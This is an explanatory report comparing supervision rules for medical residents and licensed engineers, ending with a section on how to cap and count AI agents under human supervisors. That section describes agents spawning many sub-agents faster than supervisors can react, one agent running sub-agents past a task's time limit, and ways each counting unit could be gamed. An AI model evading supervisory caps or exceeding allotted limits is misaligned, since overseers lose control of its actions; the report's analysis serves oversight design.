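Medicare decides how close a supervisor must be mainly by the type of service. Teaching hospitals also loosen supervision as their trainees, called residents, become more competent. Residents are doctors who have finished medical school and are learning a specialty while treating patients. An attending physician, who has completed that training, is ultimately responsible for each patient's care. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits training programmes in the United States, writes the rules on supervising residents, and a programme that ignores them risks losing its accreditation.

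### Three levels of supervision

ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) apply in every specialty and define three levels.

| Level | What the supervising physician does |
|---|---|
| Direct | Is with the resident for the key parts of the patient's care, or follows it live over a remote link |
| Indirect | Is elsewhere, but immediately available to advise and able to provide direct supervision |
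| Oversight | Reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback |

The names resemble Medicare's, but a physician down the hall provides direct supervision under Medicare's rule and only indirect supervision under ACGME's.

First-year residents must start under direct supervision. In internal medicine, they can move to indirect supervision on hospital wards once they show enough skill, but a supervising physician must still be immediately available to come in person. New first-year residents also may not be on call from home, because nobody could supervise them adequately.

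### Who decides, and when a resident must call

The programme director decides how much supervision each resident needs, after consulting a clinical competency committee. ACGME's *Program Requirements for Graduate Medical Education in Internal Medicine* (2026) require at least three faculty members on the committee. The committee must review every resident's evaluations at least twice a year and judge progress against the Milestones, ACGME's descriptions of the skills expected in each specialty. The director makes the final decision on promotion.

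Attending physicians then decide which parts of a patient's care to hand over, based on the resident's skill and the patient's needs. A resident who treats most pneumonia patients without an attending in the room might need one there for a patient who is much sicker. Kansas's rule for physician assistants is cruder because it depends only on clinical hours.

ACGME has no national list of events that a resident must always report to the attending. Each programme must write its own guidelines on when residents have to contact a supervisor and define when a supervisor has to be physically present. A programme might require a call whenever a patient needs to move to intensive care. A programme can tailor its list to its hospital, but the common rules don't prevent a very short one.

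Any such list works only if the resident recognises the event. Supervising physician assistants by telephone has the same weakness. ACGME partly addresses the problem for residents by requiring those in internal medicine to show that they can identify the limits of their knowledge.

Hospitals have a reason to loosen supervision early, because a resident who can work under indirect supervision takes up less of an attending's time. ACGME's main check on this is information from residents. AAIM's *FAQs* (2026), guidance for programme directors in internal medicine, explains that the committee overseeing the programmes' accreditation uses annual surveys of residents and faculty. Residents must also be able to evaluate their teachers anonymously in writing. Residents know better than inspectors whether a supervisor answers the phone, but they may hesitate to criticise a programme whose accreditation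 matters to their careers.

### Limits on the trainee's patients

Internal medicine also limits how many hospital patients residents may look after. Senior residents, in their second or third year, supervise first-year residents under the attending and have their own limits.

| Maximum number of patients | First-year resident | Senior supervising one first-year resident | Senior supervising two or more |
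|---|---|---|---|
| New patients per admitting day | 5, plus 2 transfers | no separate limit | 10, plus 4 transfers |
| New patients in 48 hours | 8 | no separate limit | 16 |
| Patients under ongoing care | 10 | 14 | 20 |

Most of the ratios described so far limit either a worker's patients or the number of people a supervisor oversees. These rules limit both the trainee's patients and the total number of patients the supervisor oversees. A senior with two first-year residents can let each carry the full ten patients, but adding a third doesn't raise the total, so the three would average fewer than seven each. Unlike California's limit on physician assistants, these rules stop a hospital from giving a senior more patients to oversee by assigning more trainees.

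Residents are supervised less closely as they demonstrate skill, but their patient limits depend on their year of training. A first-year resident who moves to indirect supervision after three months still may not care for more than ten patients. The limits are maximums, because ACGME also requires programmes to consider how ill the patients are, how able the resident is and what support is available. This requirement adds judgment to a fixed limit, as California's acuity duty does for nurses.

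The rules for hospital wards set no patient limit for the attending, the most senior supervisor. Programmes need only monitor and limit how many attendings each resident works with, to protect communication and teaching.

The numbers have changed little in more than a decade. ACGME (2013) set the same limits for first-year residents, and ACGME (2016) set the same limits on new patients for seniors with more than one first-year resident. In September, ACGME published proposed changes to its common rules for comment (*Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy*, 2026). The changes would apply from July 2028.

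### What happens when residents have more patients

The most detailed evidence on residents' load came from a trial of shift length. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, tested whether shorter shifts would reduce errors in six American children's intensive care units. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of 16 hours or less, in random order. Physicians observed the residents for 72,102 hours, nurses checked patients' charts, and reviewers who did not know which schedule was in use classified the errors.

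On the shorter shifts, residents slept almost four hours more a week but made more serious errors, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0. The adjusted relative risk was 1.53 (confidence interval 1.37 to 1.72). Each resident also had more patients, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7. The error rates already account for the number of patients, so patients on the shorter schedule were individually at greater risk.

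Differences between the units suggest that patient load was at least partly responsible. The three units with the most patients per resident at the start all had more errors on shorter shifts, while the unit with the fewest had fewer errors. Charles Czeisler, one of the researchers, says in Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* that residents at one unit already had ten patients each, while those at another had only four or five. In an earlier trial at Brigham that kept workload constant, residents made 36% more serious errors on the schedule with long shifts.

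However, the researchers randomised the schedule but not the number of patients per resident. When they adjusted for this load, the relative risk of errors on shorter shifts was 0.54, 0.74 or 1.32, depending on how their model treated it, so shorter shifts could have nearly halved errors or raised them by about a third. Shorter shifts also brought more handovers, because every patient got a new resident each evening.

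Errors not involving residents (the units' total minus the residents' errors) rose even more steeply, from 52.5 to 84.2 per 1,000 patient-days. Overloaded residents may have caught fewer of their colleagues' mistakes, or something else may have changed in the units. The trial is a good reason to limit how many patients residents care for, but it can't show whether ten is the right limit for a first-year resident on an adult ward.

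### Whether closer supervision reduces errors

A randomised trial has also tested closer supervision. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) studied a general medical service at a large teaching hospital for nine months. Each of 22 attendings joined the residents' work rounds on already admitted patients for part of the trial, and was available but did not join them for the other part. The trial included 1,259 patients, according to HealthDay's *Direct supervision by attendings doesn't reduce medical errors* (2018).

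Closer supervision did not significantly reduce medical errors. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increased attending supervision may not reduce medical errors* adds that residents spoke less when the attending was present and felt less efficient and less independent. Attendings rated the quality of care higher when they joined the rounds, but they were rating care they had helped provide. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician at the University of Utah, notes that the study covered a single hospital whose programme emphasises residents' independence, so its residents may have been unusually ready to work without an attending present.

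Supervision was fairly close in both arms of the trial. Residents in the looser arm could still call an attending, and the extra rounds covered only patients the team already knew. A sample of this size could also miss a modest benefit. The result supports letting residents see such patients without an attending present, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if the attending were hard to reach.

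Another study, *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure*, changed the number of trainees per attending. A public hospital in Los Angeles County split some of its teams, which had five residents per attending, into teams with three or two. Residents and attendings consistently rated teaching, time for patients and quality of life higher on the smaller teams. Length of stay, readmissions and deaths did not differ, but the smaller teams treated only 184 patients, compared with 990 on the standard teams. If 2% of patients died, the smaller teams would have had about four deaths, too few to reveal a difference.

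The time a trainee works unchecked may matter more than the number of trainees. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* uses past records from three hospitals in Taiwan. Patients whose resident worked independently for 30 to 120 minutes did no worse on return visits within 72 hours or deaths within seven days than those whose resident did so for less than 30 minutes. Beyond 120 minutes, return visits and costs were higher. This doesn't prove that the longer independent time caused these increases, because attendings probably take longer to reach patients when the department is crowded, and crowding can itself make care worse.

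Supervision may also fail to make up for inexperience. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors*, a study of one hospital's records, found that supervised residents and interns had a markedly higher risk of medication errors than attendings. Errors occurred in about 0.1% of operations, and none caused permanent harm. Part of the gap could come from reporting, since an operation with both a trainee and a supervisor has two people who might report a mistake.

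### Promotion by skill or by time

ACGME's rules combine observed skill with time served. An internal medicine programme must include at least 30 months of clinical experience, however quickly a resident learns. During the programme, patient limits change with the year of training, and supervision is supposed to depend on the resident's competence. At the end, the director must verify that the resident has the skills to practise independently.

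Judgments of competence are partly subjective. *Micromanagement During Clinical Supervision* cites surveys in which residents tended to want less supervision than attendings wanted to give, and describes the right level as a matter of interpretation. Attendings may also supervise more closely for reasons unrelated to the resident's ability. According to *Trainee Autonomy and Supervision in the Modern Clinical Learning Environment*, attendings have taken on a larger role because hospitals press them to meet quality targets and limits on residents' hours disrupt team continuity.

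Residents in the Taiwanese hospitals also had less independence during the first months of the academic year. That could be a sensible response to inexperience or a rule of thumb applied to strong and weak residents alike. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* identifies the start of the academic year and residents' progress through training as the most promising targets for improving patients' outcomes. It also finds that research on training seldom examines those outcomes. Nobody seems to have compared patient outcomes under residents promoted for observed competence with outcomes under residents promoted for time served.

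### The assumptions behind graded supervision

Graded supervision assumes that supervisors can assess each trainee individually. The ACGME supports this by requiring supervision assignments long enough for faculty to judge a resident's knowledge and skills. The competency committee also combines several people's evaluations, so the assessment shouldn't depend on one attending's opinion.

Another assumption is that a skill shown in March will still be there in April. That is reasonable for a doctor's knowledge, which does not change overnight as an AI agent's abilities can with a new version, but a doctor's performance varies with fatigue. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* analysed 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 first-year residents and compared each resident's months with one another. Compared with months without any shifts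 of 24 hours or more, the odds of reporting a significant fatigue-related error were 3.5 times as high in months with one to four such shifts and 7.5 times as high in months with five or more. The residents reported their own errors and knew how long they had worked, which probably inflated these figures.

ACGME addresses fatigue with separate limits that apply to all residents, however competent. Residents may work at most 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and 24 hours at a stretch, plus up to four hours for handovers and teaching. In 2011 ACGME limited first-year residents to 16 hours at a stretch, but it dropped that limit in 2017 after a trial of surgical residents found no effect on deaths or serious complications.

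A supervisor who trusts a resident on one ward because of good work on another assumes that the resident's mistakes in one setting predict their mistakes in others. None of these studies tested that assumption. ACGME's rules rely on it only partly, because internal medicine programmes must assess residents in all clinical settings, and supervision can become closer again for a riskier patient or an unfamiliar procedure.

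A rule that loosens supervision as competence is shown should specify who judges competence and for which tasks, and should allow supervision to tighten again. It should also keep a separate workload limit that applies regardless of performance.

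## Requiring control instead of a number: engineers' responsible charge, and supervision that exists only on paper

Residents in internal medicine have fixed limits on their patients, but American engineering boards generally set no limit on how many people or projects a licensed engineer may supervise. Instead, they require the engineer who seals a design to have controlled the work on it. A board can revoke the licence of an engineer who seals work without controlling it, but only if it discovers the violation.

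### What counts as control

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards of the US states and territories, writes a model law for legislatures to adopt. The *Model Law* (2023) defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering or surveying work. That phrase could describe an engineer who works through every calculation or one who meets the team once a week, so boards have added more detailed tests.

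NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022) set four conditions for responsible charge, and the engineer must meet and document all of them. The client must have asked the engineer, or someone in the engineer's firm, for the documents. The engineer must supervise their preparation and contribute before they are complete. The engineer must review the final version. The engineer must also have the authority to make any necessary changes, and must make them. The conditions are the same for remote work, so the engineer doesn't have to be in the same building as the team.

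California has had its own rule since 1977. *Responsible Charge*, in the California Code of Regulations, focuses on decisions that could endanger life, health or property, such as which alternatives to investigate, which materials to use and how to test the finished work. The engineer must make these decisions, or review and approve them before anyone carries them out. If someone else recommends a design standard, the engineer must decide whether it applies to the project before using it. Running the firm's accounts or outranking other engineers there doesn't count as responsible charge.

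The California rule also includes a test of whether an engineer had control. Engineers licensed in the relevant branch may ask about decisions on the project, such as the method of analysis, the choice of materials or the cost of other solutions. The engineer who signed must answer in enough detail to leave little doubt about his or her technical knowledge of the work. The engineer must have made or approved each decision with sufficient knowledge of the project, but doesn't have to prove that it was the best one.

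North Carolina combines these approaches in a rule that took effect in May 2024. The table compares the three.

| | Model rules | California | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Supervises the preparation and contributes before the documents are complete | Makes decisions, or approves them before anyone carries them out | Examines and directs the work throughout its development |
| Authority | Can make necessary changes, and makes them | Decides whether other people's criteria and recommendations apply | Can change, reject or approve both work in progress and the final product |
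| Knowledge | Reviews the final documents | Can answer questions from engineers in the same branch | Knows the scope and limits of the work and can answer questions about it |
| Proof | Must document every condition | Answers to the questions | Must keep records and bears the burden of proof |

The question test is harder to satisfy with paperwork than the others. Anyone can sign a form saying they supervised a design, but an engineer who never discussed the foundations will struggle to explain why the team rejected a cheaper type of foundation. The test is less reliable for old projects, because an engineer who supervised the work may have forgotten the reasons for a decision made eight years ago, and one who didn't may have time to study the file before the interview.

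Several engineers may each have charge of part of a large project. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, in its *NC Bulletin* (2025), quotes the rule that when several professionals seal the same drawing, a note under each seal must state which subject that person is responsible for. Without these notes, a structural engineer and an electrical engineer could each claim after a fire that the other had approved the wiring.

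### Why checking finished drawings is not enough

Plan stamping means that an engineer seals drawings someone else prepared without the engineer's supervision. Typically a drafter or contractor designs something for a client, then pays an engineer to look over the finished drawings and seal them. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that an engineer must be involved from conception to completion, and that reviewing finished documents without any part in the design doesn't amount to responsible charge.

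An engineer who reviews only finished drawings can miss problems, mainly because the drawings leave out much of what the designer knew. A drawing may show a beam strong enough for an ordinary living room, but not that the owner plans to fill the room with bookshelves. The designer learns this from site visits and client meetings that the reviewing engineer did not attend. The reviewer could therefore check the beam against the building code and find nothing wrong with it.

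The timing of an engineer's review also matters. At the start of a project, an engineer can reject a poor foundation design at little cost. Once the drawings are complete and the contractor has a start date, rejecting it means redrawing the plans and delaying construction, and an engineer paid by the contractor has a reason to let doubtful choices pass.

In *PE signing plans*, an online forum discussion, a solar panel installer defends having a structural engineer review the company's finished plans, supply calculations and stamp the relevant pages. The installer argues that the company may legally do the rest of the design itself and that the arrangement is ethical.

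That argument is stronger than it first appears, because the engineer does more than read. If the only engineering question is whether a roof can carry the panels, an engineer who measures the roof, chooses the loads and does the calculation has controlled that part of the work. California expressly lets an engineer take charge of one portion of a project. But if the engineer accepts the installer's figures for the age and spacing of the rafters, the accuracy of the calculation depends on someone the engineer didn't supervise.

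The model rules also let a successor engineer take over and seal a design when the original engineer is unavailable, or when a standard design needs adapting to a new site. The successor must redo the professional work, including the calculations and the research into building codes, but need not redraw the plans. Redoing that work would take enough time to make most plan stamping unprofitable.

Sometimes a client or public authority requires an engineer to seal work that the engineer didn't supervise, such as drawings that record what a contractor actually built. NCEES's *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025) warns that sealing such drawings may break state law. If an engineer must seal them anyway, it recommends adding a note that lists the sources of the information and states that the engineer cannot guarantee its accuracy. The note lets the engineer disclose how little control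 they had, much as Medicare's undirected category does for an anesthesiologist who missed a required task.

### North Carolina's change from employment to control

Until May 2024, an engineer in North Carolina could take responsible charge only of work by his or her own employees. Tripp explains in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* that the old rule required the engineer or an employee to handle all contact with clients, control the finances, oversee training and supervise every stage of the job. The new rule removes the word "employee", so an engineer may now take responsible charge of work by a subcontractor.

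Employment is easy to check from a payroll but is weak evidence of supervision. Tripp, the board's lawyer, writes that engineers can no longer satisfy the rule by hiring employees without adequately supervising them. Medicare is moving in the opposite direction with its new employment rule for remote monitoring. Both regulators want the person in charge to have real control, but they disagree about whether employment shows it.

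The new rule makes the engineer prove responsible charge with records, calculations, drawings and other documents. If the board instead had to prove that an engineer did not supervise a subcontractor, it would need a witness or an admission. Now an engineer with no notes, messages or marked-up drafts has a weak defence. An engineer could invent records later, but inventing six months of correspondence with a subcontractor is difficult and risky.

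Tripp recommends ten questions that Stacey Smith, a former board member, published in 2016. Some are about the work, such as whether the engineer set the criteria, could require changes and took part from start to finish. Others are about the people doing it, such as whether the engineer trained them and knows their methods and abilities. An engineer will find it harder to answer yes to the questions about the people for a subcontractor hired last month than for an employee of ten years. The rule now treats both relationships alike, but the questions suggest that a new subcontractor's work needs closer attention.

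### The limit that a duty of control implies

Smith also asks whether the engineer spent enough time during the work to understand its details. This implies a limit on volume, though neither the model law nor North Carolina's rule states one. An engineer who works 1,800 hours a year and needs 20 hours to supervise a modest building properly can take charge of at most 90 a year. The limit would be 360 for simple projects that need five hours each, and six for bridges that need 300.

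This limit adapts to the work, unlike a fixed ratio. An engineer may supervise one inexperienced designer on a hospital or ten experienced ones on similar warehouses, and the limit depends on the time needed in each case. But because no rule states the limit as a number, an engineer whose employer assigns a twentieth project cannot cite one to refuse. The model rules do require engineers to notify the employer or client, and any appropriate authority, if someone overrules their professional judgment and public safety is at risk. That protects an engineer who objects to a particular design better than one who is too busy to review the work closely.

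### Sealing work produced with AI

Engineering software has long done calculations that engineers once did by hand, but newer AI tools can also propose designs and write reports. In August 2025, delegates from the state boards adopted a position statement on AI at the NCEES annual meeting, according to the NCEES newsletter, *Licensure Exchange* (2025). The statement treats AI as a tool and leaves the licensed engineer responsible for every decision. Under the statement, engineers must check AI output independently before using it and must not use AI to work outside their competence. The output should be verifiable, with a record of the methods, data and assumptions behind it.

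The statement is not binding by itself. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) and noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. NCEES urges each board to write its own guidelines or rules.

North Carolina had done so the month before the delegates met. The board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) apply the state's ordinary rule on responsible charge to AI and are stricter than the NCEES statement. The engineer must oversee all the data that goes into the AI and be able to reproduce the output without AI. The guidelines also tell engineers to use only data that a licensee has verified, and to keep records of inputs, outputs, validation and their assessment of the tool.

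The requirement that engineers be able to reproduce the output limits the difficulty of the work they can seal more than its volume. It rules out sealing an analysis the engineer doesn't understand. But an engineer who can calculate the size of one beam could reproduce any of the 5,000 beams in an AI's design for a tower, even without time to redo them all. The duty to check the output takes more time, although neither document specifies how much the engineer must check.

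The two documents also differ on how the engineer takes part. North Carolina requires direct involvement in reviewing and supervising both work in progress and the final product. The NCEES statement also asks engineers to oversee "all critical processes", but its most specific duty is to check outputs. If an AI tool produces a complete design in one step, there may be no work in progress to supervise, and an engineer who checks the result is rather like someone reviewing a drafter's finished plans. North Carolina's wording handles this case better because it pushes the engineer to break the task into stages and make the main decisions along the way.

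Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board who is not a licensed engineer, argues in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that a board learns little from the fact that an engineer used AI. She suggests that investigators ask whether it was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under suitable oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility. She also recommends that firms start by using AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and summaries, before using it on anything an engineer will seal.

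Other regulators take the same general view. In Alberta, APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) reminds engineers that their existing ethical and professional duties still apply. In Newfoundland and Labrador, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) supports responsible and transparent use and gives examples of appropriate and inappropriate uses. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) says engineers remain responsible for the final decision. American architects' boards want the architect to remain in "responsible control", their equivalent of responsible charge. They plan to reassess what that requires when architects use AI, according to the trade publication Building Enclosure.

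Neither the NCEES statement nor the North Carolina guidelines limit how much AI-assisted work one engineer may seal. Both rely on proper checking being slow enough to limit the volume, but an engineer who skips the checks can seal much more, and the drawings may look the same.

### Plan stamping, forged seals and penalties

Sealing work without preparing or supervising it remains one of the most frequent violations in Texas, according to PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics in Texas*. Some engineers do it to save time, and others do it because employers or clients pressure them. PDH-Pro sells courses to engineers and benefits if they worry about discipline, so its ranking is weaker evidence than a board's count would be.

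A seal can also be false because someone other than its owner applied it. The Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2016) dealt with a complaint about drawings for metal buildings at two churches. The drawings carried an engineer's seal and signature, but the complaint alleged that the company behind them had used both without his knowledge or permission. The company's owner had never held an Alabama engineering licence. An engineer from another firm made the complaint in January 2015, nearly five months after the date on the first set of drawings.

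ENR's *Florida Board*, a report in a construction trade magazine, describes a much larger case in Florida, in which a man allegedly forged his father's signature and used his engineer's seal to approve building inspections after the father died in 2018. The projects included a nine-storey apartment building in Miami Beach. The state board filed a complaint with 724 counts and sought up to $5,000 for each, about $3.6 million in total.

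Plan stamping differs from forgery because the engineer has chosen to stamp plans for a fee without supervising the work, and is not the victim of a stolen seal. But both offences put a licensed engineer's name on a design that no licensed engineer controlled, and a building department that checks only for a seal would accept either.

Penalties for licensed engineers usually start low. PDH-Pro's *Florida PE Disciplinary Cases* groups inadequate supervision with other negligence and lists the typical penalties as a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, two years' probation, an ethics course, project reviews and a public reprimand. For failing to sign, seal or date documents, penalties under the Florida Administrative Code range from a reprimand, a $1,000 fine and a year's probation to a $5,000 fine and loss of the licence.

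A $5,000 fine would hardly deter a busy plan stamper. Suppose an engineer charges $200 to seal a set of plans and spends ten minutes on each. Sealing 500 sets a year would bring in $100,000 for about 83 hours of work, and the fine would equal the fees from 25 sets. The threat of losing the licence matters more, because an engineer without one can no longer sell seals or do any other work that requires it.

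Probation can also make plan stamping unprofitable. Under the California Code of Regulations, a condition of probation can be that engineers practise only if another engineer in the same branch, whom the board approves in advance, reviews their work. The reviewer must initial every document that the engineer seals. If the reviewer spent an hour on each of the 500 sets, the review would take 500 hours a year. The state can also hold the reviewer responsible for the work, although the reviewer could become as careless as the engineer.

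### How boards find out, and what they miss

The Alabama case came to light because another engineer complained. The model rules require licensed engineers to tell the board if they have reason to believe that anyone has broken the licensing rules. Engineers are well placed to notice violations because they see one another's drawings and can recognise an implausible design. But they may hesitate to report a colleague or a firm that sends them work, and they rarely see how the drawings were produced.

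The model rules require each board to publish a list of licensees and update it every year, so a building department could discover that a seal belongs to someone whose licence has expired. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Perry Valdez of New Mexico's licensing board recommends that boards use social media to urge people to check a licensee's identity and status, and adds that investigators can search public posts for evidence of unlicensed work. These checks would not expose an engineer with a valid licence who sealed drawings without supervising their preparation.

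The first three orders listed for 2019 in the Maryland Department of Labor's *Disciplinary Actions* punish engineers for failing to meet continuing education requirements, and one from 2022 fines an engineer $1,000 for working and sealing documents with a lapsed licence. A clerk can find such offences by comparing dates and certificates, but to find plan stamping, someone has to question the engineer about a particular design.

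Margaret Whelan, who runs Arizona's optometry board, wrote in the same NCEES issue that regulators often used to investigate only after obvious failures. She thinks they now work more systematically, but gives no figures. Accidents are a poor way to find plan stamping, because designs usually include a margin of safety and the drafter may be competent, so most buildings made from such plans probably stand up. A fault may appear only decades later, in a severe storm or earthquake.

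Published orders include only the cases that someone noticed and the board could prove, so they cannot show how common plan stamping is. A rise in orders might mean more plan stamping or better detection. NCEES's chief executive, Davy McDowell, described fraudulent seals and documents as a "growing issue" in August 2026 but gave no count.

Sealing an implausible number of documents could be a more useful warning sign. If a simple project needs at least five hours of an engineer's time, an engineer who seals 500 in a year would have to spend 2,500 hours on them. The model rules on seals do not require engineers to report how many documents they seal. But where building departments keep permits electronically, a board could count the seals on them and question the engineers with the highest totals. Some of those engineers would have good explanations, such as a standard design repeated across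 a housing estate.

### Physicians who lend their names

Medicine has a similar problem with medical directors and supervising physicians, who can do the job conscientiously or collect a fee and rarely look at a chart. A medical spa, which offers treatments such as cosmetic injections, may need a physician to take responsibility for its medical work. Hospices must have a medical director to participate in Medicare. In states that require a physician's involvement, a nurse practitioner may pay a physician to sign a collaboration agreement.

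A flat monthly fee can reward neglect. Suppose a physician signs supervision agreements with ten clinics for $1,000 a month each. The physician earns $250 an hour by supervising for four hours a month at each clinic, but $4,000 an hour by spending only 15 minutes a month signing papers for each. State limits on the number of assistants per physician do not prevent this.

An absent physician can also be harder to identify than an engineer who stamps plans. Each sealed drawing names the engineer responsible for it, and an investigator can ask about it years later. A patient at a medical spa may never learn the medical director's name, and the director's work, mostly training staff, approving procedures and reviewing charts, may leave no record unless someone requires one.

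Supervision in medicine can be nominal and still legal, since a physician who only answers the occasional telephone call may have met the terms of the supervision agreement. The same physician would fail North Carolina's test for engineers, which requires them to know the scope of the work, have authority over it while it is in progress and be able to answer questions about particular decisions.

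Payment records can reveal supervision that exists only on paper when charts do not. Federal law forbids paying a physician to refer Medicare patients, and a hospice that pays a director who does no work may be doing that. Investigators can compare the director's pay with the hours worked, much as Medicare's auditors can compare an anesthesiologist's claims with the times of the operations. This works only where payment records exist and a public insurer has a reason to check them. At many medical spas, patients pay for their own treatment, so regulators depend more on complaints from patients and staff.

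### Judging control before anything goes wrong

The best argument for a duty of control is that it addresses what a supervisor does. An engineer can neglect two junior staff and still comply with any reasonable ratio. A duty of control applies however many people an engineer supervises, and it lets a capable engineer supervise more people when the work is easy. It also attaches to a personal licence, so an engineer who accepts too much work risks losing their livelihood. Under the model law, boards can also discipline firms, which matters when the employer sets the workload.

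Critics can reply that a board judges control only after harm has occurred, when a ratio might have prevented it. A hospital inspector can find a breach of California's nurse ratio even if no patient has been injured. Engineering investigations often start from a complaint or a failure, when the building may already be occupied.

That criticism applies more to how boards usually enforce the duty than to the duty itself. California's question test doesn't require an accident first, so a board could choose sealed drawings at random and ask the engineers to explain them. Ohio has about 30,000 registered engineers and surveyors, according to its board's director in the October 2025 NCEES newsletter, although roughly half live in other states. Questioning one in 100 each year would mean 300 interviews. At half a day each, the interviews would take 150 working days, which is less than one full-time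 post. The board would also need time to prepare and to find reviewers in each branch of engineering.

Random interviews would catch few offenders. An engineer would have about a 10% chance of being selected over ten years, and could prepare once the board announced which drawings it wanted to discuss. But the interviews would produce the first reasonable estimate of how often engineers seal work they didn't control. If six of 300 failed, the true rate would probably be between about 1% and 4%. The board could also interview the engineers who seal the most documents, since they are more likely to be supervising only on paper.

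A numerical limit would still help an honest engineer who needs a reason to refuse more work. There is less evidence for choosing one than in nursing, because buildings fail much more rarely than patients die, and often long after they are designed. A study linking an engineer's workload to collapses would need decades of data. Researchers could instead count the errors that building departments find in drawings before construction, and compare engineers who seal many projects with those who seal few.

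A duty of control works best when supervisors must keep records and prove they exercise it, and when the regulator can test their control before anything goes wrong. A rule's drafters can add a volume threshold that triggers such a test, without treating every supervisor below it as safe.

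## Choosing what to count when the workers are AI agents

A licensing board that suspects an engineer of taking on too much work can count the drawings that carry the engineer's seal. AI agents are harder to count because one agent can start others, run as many copies at once, or do the work of several older agents. If a supervisor directs six agents and each starts five sub-agents, the supervisor has six agents under a rule that counts only those a person instructs, and 36 under a rule that counts every running agent. Only the first rule would put the supervisor within a cap of ten.

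### Why the number of agents is unstable

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied three programming agents that can decide when to start sub-agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. Each attempted 354 tasks twice, once with sub-agents allowed and once without. On the hard tasks in the most demanding set, Claude Code started an average of 134 sub-agents per task, with about 25 running at once at its peak. Kimi Code started half as many, 67, but had about 37 running at once at its peak. Codex averaged at most three at once on any set of tasks.

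A cap on agents running at once would therefore restrict Kimi Code most, while a cap on the number started per task or per day would restrict Claude Code most. Rules for human workers use both methods. California counts the physician assistants a physician supervises at any one time, while teaching hospitals also limit the new patients a resident admits in a day.

The number of agents can also change faster than a supervisor could react. In one run, Kimi Code worked alone for 17.5 minutes and then started 20 sub-agents within 11 seconds. It waited for all of them and allowed them two hours, although the task had a 40-minute limit. Two finished, the other 18 were still running at the deadline, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. A supervisor would have counted one agent at minute 17 and 21 at minute 18. Only software that refuses to start more agents could enforce a cap at that speed.

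Each sub-agent adds less to the supervisor's work than a main agent does, because sub-agents report to the main agent, which combines their results. But they make mistakes that a single agent would not. Li and colleagues examined 1,062 runs in which sub-agents were allowed and found coordination failures in 650. In some, sub-agents overwrote one another's files, and in others the main agent left part of the task unassigned. Counting six agents ignores that risk, while counting 36 treats a sub-agent that reads one file as equal to an agent that directs the whole task.

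Even two agents working alone on similar tasks can need very different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. If this rate is the share of tasks a person checks, 1,000 tasks would require 392 reviews with one system and 296 with the other, so a supervisor could have about a third more work with the same number of agents.

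### Six things a cap could count

Suppose the supervisor with six agents works for an insurer, and the agents process claims. Counting sub-agents, there are 36 agents. In an hour, each takes 100 actions, such as opening a file or calculating a payment, and together they settle claims worth $120,000 for 60 customers. They send 24 of those claims to the supervisor for approval, and a proper check of each takes three minutes.

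| Counting unit | Count in the example | Who could check it from records | Easiest way to game it | Closest human rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents a person instructs | 6 | The employer, or an inspector with its records of who started each agent | Put one agent in charge of the others | Physician assistants per physician |
| Running sessions | 36 | The employer and the company hosting the agents | Give one session many jobs | Overlapping operations per anesthesiologist |
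| Actions | 3,600 an hour | The same two companies | Combine many steps into one command | None |
| Decisions needing review | 24 an hour | The employer, from approval records | Send fewer decisions for review | Share of a physician assistant's charts that a physician reviews |
| Money or people affected | $120,000 and 60 customers an hour | Banks, customers and auditors | Move high-stakes work into a category without a price | Patients per nurse |
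| Supervisor minutes | 72 needed in each hour | The employer, from the supervisor's activity records | Leave a page open without reading it | Hours of care per nursing-home resident |

With only six agents, the supervisor needs 72 minutes to do each hour's reviews. Counting agents or sessions would not show this overload.

Counting only the agents that a person instructs directly is simple, and supervisors would know their own number. But the insurer could put a seventh agent in charge of the six, and the count would fall from six to one even though 37 agents would be running. A company could also register "the claims agent" once and run 500 copies, so the law would have to count running copies, not products.

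A session is one continuous run of an agent with its own working memory, and the software can record when it starts and ends. The company that hosts the agent may hold a second copy of that record, which makes it harder for an employer to falsify. But a session may last two minutes or a week. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in a Microsoft research organisation who regularly run several programming sessions at once. One opened a new session whenever earlier material might confuse the agent. A cap on sessions would penalise this good practice if the old sessions stayed open.

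Actions are the easiest unit to log in detail and probably the least useful for a cap. In the most demanding set of tasks that Li and colleagues used, allowing sub-agents raised the average number of commands Claude Code ran per task from 107 to 792, but raised the share of tests it passed only from 45.8% to 48.7%. Most actions need no human attention, but a single command can delete thousands of files. A limit on actions would mainly encourage agents to do more with each command.

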